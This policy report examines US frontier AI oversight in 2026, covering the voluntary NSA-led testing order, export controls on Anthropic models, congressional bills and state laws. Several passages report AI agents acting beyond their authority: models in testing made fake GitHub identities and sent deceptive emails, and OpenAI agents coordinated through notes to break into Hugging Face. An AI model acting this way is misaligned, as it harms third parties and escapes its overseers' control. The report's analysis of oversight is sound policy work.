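In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington as the main reason the White House reversed its position.

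Officials considered several plans over the next few weeks. Under one, the Pentagon would have tested the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Another would have given the government first access to new models without letting it block them, according to The New York Times, as cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Meanwhile, CAISI reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May. Four of the six companies that later signed the accord therefore already had federal testing agreements. Meta and Nvidia were not among the companies named.

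On 21 May Trump abruptly cancelled the signing of an executive order on pre-release testing, as binarybreakaway (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. He worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the draft would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release. Companies now release new flagship models every few months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a model's commercial life. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's testing as mandatory, but other accounts don't. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit,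 without a ceremony.

### How the order's scheme works

Executive Order 14409 mostly concerns the defence of government computer systems. Its third section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the scheme for new models, which has four stages:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack, and decide what level of ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
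2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model before the public does, mainly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

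The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. News reports usually describe the 30 days as the period before public release instead.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the job of designing the scheme. The order doesn't name an agency to run the tests once a company has submitted a model. It doesn't mention CAISI, which Gizmodo describes as the government's main AI testing unit, though the departments must consult the head of CAISI's parent agency.

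The order's benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also doesn't require anyone to test whether a model breaks into systems without being instructed to, which the accord's most specific promise addresses. CAISI may look at more under its own agreements, since officials hoped early access would reveal threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", according to Insurance Journal.

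Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nothing requires them to tell the public. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Before that, outsiders could read CAISI's findings on some models.

The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. Suppose that in the third week of a review the NSA found that a model could take over the control systems of a power company. Officials could ask the developer to add safeguards or to start with a few vetted customers. They could also warn power companies and help them fix the flaws through a clearinghouse that the order creates to coordinate repairs. This head start for defenders is probably the scheme's main practical benefit. But if the developer insisted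 on releasing the model the following week, the order would give the NSA no power to stop it. The order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The scheme resembles the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, but less closely than PPC Land claims. Biden required companies to report their own test results but not to hand over models, whereas Trump asks for the models themselves but doesn't require companies to provide them. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

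### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a general rule. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States, so the letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

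Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones. Export controls formally restrict only foreigners' access, but they can end Americans' access too, because almost any product on the open internet has foreign users.

The government didn't publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities". By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by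 the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the government wants to keep it from. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

Trump was referring to this temporary ban when he said in September that he had stopped Anthropic. The ban shows that the government can take a model off the market within days. It isn't evidence that Anthropic had refused a review under the new order, because Lutnick cited diversion as the reason and the detailed rules for reviews did not exist yet. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

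OpenAI was the next company to come under government pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". On X, Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but its main rival's best models were still under export controls at the time.

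### The framework that companies couldn't photograph

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn the scheme into a working framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended must rely largely on memory.

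The public knows about the framework from leaks, mostly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't publish the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The document doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person familiar with it summed up the approach as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

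This definition is narrower than the order's because it excludes models with published weights, even those that pass the NSA's threshold for hacking ability. Such models are arguably harder to deal with, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. But a voluntary scheme would probably do little about the Chinese ones. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

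During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part, rather than one office. The security is justified because government testers can cause the same kind of incident as companies do. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while it was testing Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

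Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, in which case the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. That would be significant, since unreleased models were involved in some of the summer's worst incidents. But "employees" might mean government employees. The order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, which fits that reading at least as well.

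Officials asked for models as close to public release as possible. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced that breach to early May, when agents in the company's tests began leaving notes for one another and sharing ways to break into systems. Reviewers who received a finished model weeks or months later might learn that it was capable of such an attack, but only after the attack had happened.

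### Voluntary, secret and open to favouritism

Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the government cannot rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, sees it as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything Biden attempted.

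Adam Conner makes the fullest case for the second view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats. He argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because after the government restricted Anthropic, no other developer could treat a request as optional. But he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects that Congress has not explicitly authorized the president to decide which models companies may release.

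McGuire and Conner could both be right. A company on good terms with the White House could skip the review or ignore its findings without penalty, while one on bad terms could suddenly lose its best product. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over the attempt to label it a supply chain risk, so it had reason to doubt that officials would treat it like other companies. The administration's answer is that the order bans mandatory licensing. That ban limits what the scheme can require, but not how officials can use their other powers while a company decides whether to volunteer.

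The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which description fits. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". If the NSA announced that a model had passed, nobody outside the process could tell whether the test was difficult. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the tests would help developers train their models to pass and might show attackers which techniques work. This justifies classifying the benchmark, but the order doesn't classify the framework itself. When reporters asked why the White House wouldn't publish the framework, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

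De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, explains how the government could be more open without the NSA publishing its test questions. For decades, export rules have stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before its maker needs a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The AI equivalent would be a public list of the abilities that trigger a review. She would also set a time limit for reviews, after which a model could be released by default, and let developers appeal to another authority. At the least, she wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

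Her proposals would help the companies' customers too. In June, universities, hospitals and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models lost access without warning, and no published rule set out when they would get it back.

The charge of favouritism is mostly about who gets models early. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access and finds no published criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can use a powerful hacking model to find its own weaknesses before criminals do, which gives it an advantage over a bank that isn't. Conner also worries about political favours. He writes that under secret rules, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which Trump's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical,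 and there is no public evidence that either has happened.

Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint, because few of them were present when officials presented the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish it. A large company that knows the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller one may not know whether its next model is covered. Excluding open models from the framework could spare their developers a month's delay, but it could also push cautious customers towards closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The White House said in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, which addresses the complaint about access to officials better than the one about access to the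 rules.

### The scheme after the accord

No published account indicates that the accord changed the testing scheme. None of its four steps requires a company to submit a model to the government, and the deadlines the companies accepted in December concern their own teams, auditors and directors. The accord doesn't amend the June order, though Trump could do so with another order. Two weeks after the signing, the framework was still unpublished, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Conner couldn't tell, for example, whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments.

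The accord and the federal testing scheme cover different stages of a model's development. The accord's internal controls should apply from training onwards, including the months when OpenAI's agents were learning to cooperate, but each company runs its own. Federal reviewers are independent of the company but see the model only shortly before release. A company could pass the NSA's tests without having an external auditor, or have an excellent auditor without ever showing the government anything.

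Neither gives the public a right to hear about incidents. Three weeks before the signing, in another article headed *Scoop* (2026), Axios reported that the August framework gave companies no process for publicly disclosing what an unreleased model had done in the real world. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports partly filled this gap. The Force could go further before its 120-day period ends in February 2027, for example by publishing the framework or extending the tests beyond hacking.

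## Binding rules proposed in Congress and passed by states

No federal law requires any of the accord's four steps, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, with fines for companies that break them. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, including a federal power to block dangerous models, but none seems likely to become law soon.

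### The bills blocked in September

In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure skips most of the usual steps, but a single senator can block it. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch".

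Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026), who defends him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

A kill switch would probably have done little about the summer's break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic could already turn off their own models but often noticed too late what the models had done. A related House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could help if a company hesitated, but someone would still have to tell the department about the emergency.

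The second blocked bill came from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. A Republican objection stopped it on 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority, passed the Senate around the same time. Neither Paul's objection nor the one to Warner's bill shows how many senators would have voted for the measures, because one senator's objection was enough to block each bill.

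Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also been preparing a broader AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it was the only such bill with a chance before 2027. By the morning of the signing, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress was therefore not about to pass a law that the six companies could prevent by signing the accord.

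On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a continued right for states to pass stricter laws. It called the companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

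### The three proposals in Congress

By early December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

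**The FRONTIER Act**, sponsored by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. It relies on "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check companies' safety work. In the version Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules and set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Unlike the accord, which lets a company pick any auditor it considers independent, the bill would also require the auditor to satisfy a regulator.

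The July version's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition.

But the July bill didn't protect employees who report violations, which ARI criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Employees could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel but could still lose their jobs for doing so, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. That looks like a serious omission given the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed.

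**The MONITOR Act** would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, the same day the six companies accepted deadlines under the accord. Independent verification organisations would do the checking under this bill too. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but he argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them.

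Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The comparison fits the administration's restrictions on Anthropic in June better than its testing scheme, which is officially voluntary. A company that was refused permission under a licensing law could at least argue that the regulator had misapplied the law.

**The SAFE AI Act** is the strongest of the three and the only one with a formal sponsor from each party. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, wrote the discussion draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

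Testing before internal use would fill a large gap in the current federal scheme, because several of the summer's incidents involved models that the public couldn't use. Evaluators inside the company might also have heard about problems like those OpenAI's staff raised by email.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text imposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's model caused the damage. That would give developers a reason to prevent even accidents that no auditor had thought to look for.

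The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to directly address the speed of AI development. Under it, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. According to Hashim and colleagues, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would give legal force to the slower pace Amodei called for in September.

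Its sponsors present it as an alternative to self-policing. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said more mildly that companies ought to be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

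The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until the summer of 2028.

Congress is very unlikely to pass a bill in January. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each, which would require many Republican votes.

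The new majority can hold hearings without Trump's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A committee could occasionally hold a signatory to the accord by putting its chief executive under oath and asking who the company's external auditor is and what the auditor has found.

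### Anthropic's draft

In October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, had written and been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). None of the incidents disclosed over the summer came near those figures, though the botnet Amodei warned about would easily exceed them.

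Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release, and thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its stated safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

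California's law uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for, but in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may step in. A high threshold matters much more in the draft, because officials would have to predict a disaster of that size before it happened.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

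As under the accord, a company largely writes its own safety rules, but in California it can be fined for breaking them or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Tom Wheeler's objection that companies define the scope of their own oversight therefore still partly applies.

Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53, unless its agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false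 tip in Philadelphia clearly would not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has begun registering them. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would help victims and officials respond, but such deadlines start only when the company notices the incident.

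Illinois comes closest to the accord's third step. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord's signatories promised to hire auditors in 2027, a year before the Illinois audits start, but only the Illinois requirement is legally binding.

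In September Newsom also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up California systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire either, but the two new laws could still help the accord's signatories, which otherwise have no agreed way to identify competent auditors.

The table compares the accord with these laws and the SAFE AI draft.

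| | Coverage | Outside checks | Incident reporting | Deadlines | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The accord** | Frontier models of six companies; "frontier" undefined | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company | None | Auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | None |
| **SB 53 (California)** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | No audit required | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
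| **RAISE Act (New York)** | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No audit required | Within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **SB 315 (Illinois)** | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year | Required | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | No more than $3 million |
| **SAFE AI Act (federal draft)** | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Required | Most measures 18 months after passage | Civil penalties; liability to third parties; government can block a release |

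The state fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53's main duties cover, and far less for Google or Meta. An early federal draft in June would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so a company that left a violation unfixed for 90 days could have owed $90 million. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably do more than the state fines to make large companies comply.

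Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This is more drastic than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concentrating on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

To get such an order before trial, a state normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The summer's break-ins make the danger easier to demonstrate, but Florida would also need to identify a law that OpenAI was breaking. A judge who agreed with Florida would then have to decide which safeguards were good enough, with few established standards to go by. If Florida won, one state could hold up a product that people use all over the world, which is the kind of power the Trump administration wants to take away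 from states.

### The campaign against state laws

The administration first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In 2025 it backed a moratorium that Ted Cruz was promoting in the Senate. StateScoop quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a single national standard would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" and help America stay ahead of its adversaries. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee replied that Congress couldn't block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

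Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws the department considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state law, and so do the rules agencies make under those statutes. Congress had passed nothing that displaced laws like SB 53. The president's power over grants is also limited, because Congress decides what conditions come with federal money, and courts expect those conditions to be clear and related to the grant's purpose.

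The task force can argue that a state law interferes unconstitutionally with trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A free speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 also requires companies to publish statements, but these concern their own safety procedures rather than contested political subjects, so a court might well treat the law differently.

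The order doesn't seem to have deterred the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump issued the order, Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer, and California added SB 813 and AB 1405 in September.

In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework, a set of recommendations with no legal force. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and, according to the IAPP, also opposed new federal rulemaking. If Congress had followed both positions, the public would have had little protection from the most serious risks of frontier AI beyond general law and companies' own promises. Sen. Mark Warner said the framework took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

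Over the summer, members of Congress tried to trade an override of state laws for some federal rules. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte had sponsored the July bill but did not formally sponsor the revised one.

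### Objections to binding rules

Supporters of a single national law worry about conflicting requirements. Obernolte and his fellow sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wanted uniform standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So far the patchwork isn't much of a burden, because the three state laws are similar enough that a company could probably write one framework for all of them and report every incident within 72 hours. The burden would grow if more states passed laws that conflicted, or if Florida's approach succeeded and others copied it. Congress could solve this by making the strictest state requirements national, but companies that complain about the patchwork may want weaker rules.

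Another worry is that Congress will write rules for a technology it doesn't understand well, which was roughly Paul's reason for blocking the kill switch. In his report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 fits this approach because it lets a company revise its framework whenever it learns something new, provided it explains the change publicly. However, a company can also use such revisions to weaken its framework. The SAFE AI draft tries to avoid both outdated rules and weakened frameworks by letting officials set and update the standards. That requires a lot of trust in officials, who could be slow or favour some companies over others.

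The objection about China is strongest against rules that delay releases. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow regulator could keep an American model off the market while Chinese companies carried on, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit progress deliberately. Amodei responds that democracies should eventually negotiate limits with authoritarian governments too, but nobody knows whether China would agree to them or comply.

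Rules on transparency and incident reports are much easier to defend. SB 53 had been in force for nearly a year by December, and in that time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing the world's most capable models. Since 2023, China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, largely to control political content. An American company would lose very little time in a race with China by having to tell the state within three days that its model has caused serious harm.

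## How well earlier voluntary promises were kept

As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies have kept about half of their earlier voluntary promises. They did best where a promise was visible or good for business, and worst on security and on inviting outsiders to find flaws. Research on the chemical industry suggests that such promises achieve little when nobody can punish a company for breaking them. The nuclear industry seems to have done better, but it had a regulator that could close power stations.

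### The promises to the Biden White House

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's administration in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the six companies that later signed the accord, only xAI had not made these commitments.

All 16 companies made essentially the same eight promises, which they intended to keep until regulations on the same issues took effect. The table shows the companies' average score for each promise, from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

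| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
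| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the July 2023 commitments. It omits watermarks, public reports and stolen weights, and it does not define "frontier", whereas the 2023 text named the models it considered frontier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. But the accord adds oversight. In 2023 the companies agreed to let outside experts attack their models, but they did not agree to have an auditor examine their internal controls and report to their directors. They also agreed to test how models use tools and whether the models could copy themselves, but never promised that their models would stay out of other people's computers.

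Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, and answered them using what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

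The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The result for watermarks looks better than it is, because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was still 84%. Every company published something about what its models can do, which is also good advertising. By contrast, most companies had published nothing to show that they were protecting their weights. (The two averages for that promise differ because the researchers gave Palantir full marks in their results table but counted it among the zeros elsewhere.)

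The 2023 signatories had made a promise similar to the accord's second step, but it covered the teams that deal with misuse of their products. To earn a point for this from Wang and colleagues, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did. Companies did better on outside testing. All five of the accord's signatories in the study had brought in outside experts to attack their models, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every kind of risk they had promised to test.

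The study's main limitation is that it could count only what companies disclosed. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The researchers were lenient in other ways. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though they thought encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation.

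It's also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies got credit for things they would have done anyway. Comparing the signatories with similar companies that had promised nothing would help settle this, but the study didn't include any.

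A high score did not prevent accidents either. OpenAI scored highest in the study, but its models broke into Hugging Face about a year and a half after the study's cut-off date. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had practices such as red-teaming, which is much easier than checking whether those practices work.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers also promised to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

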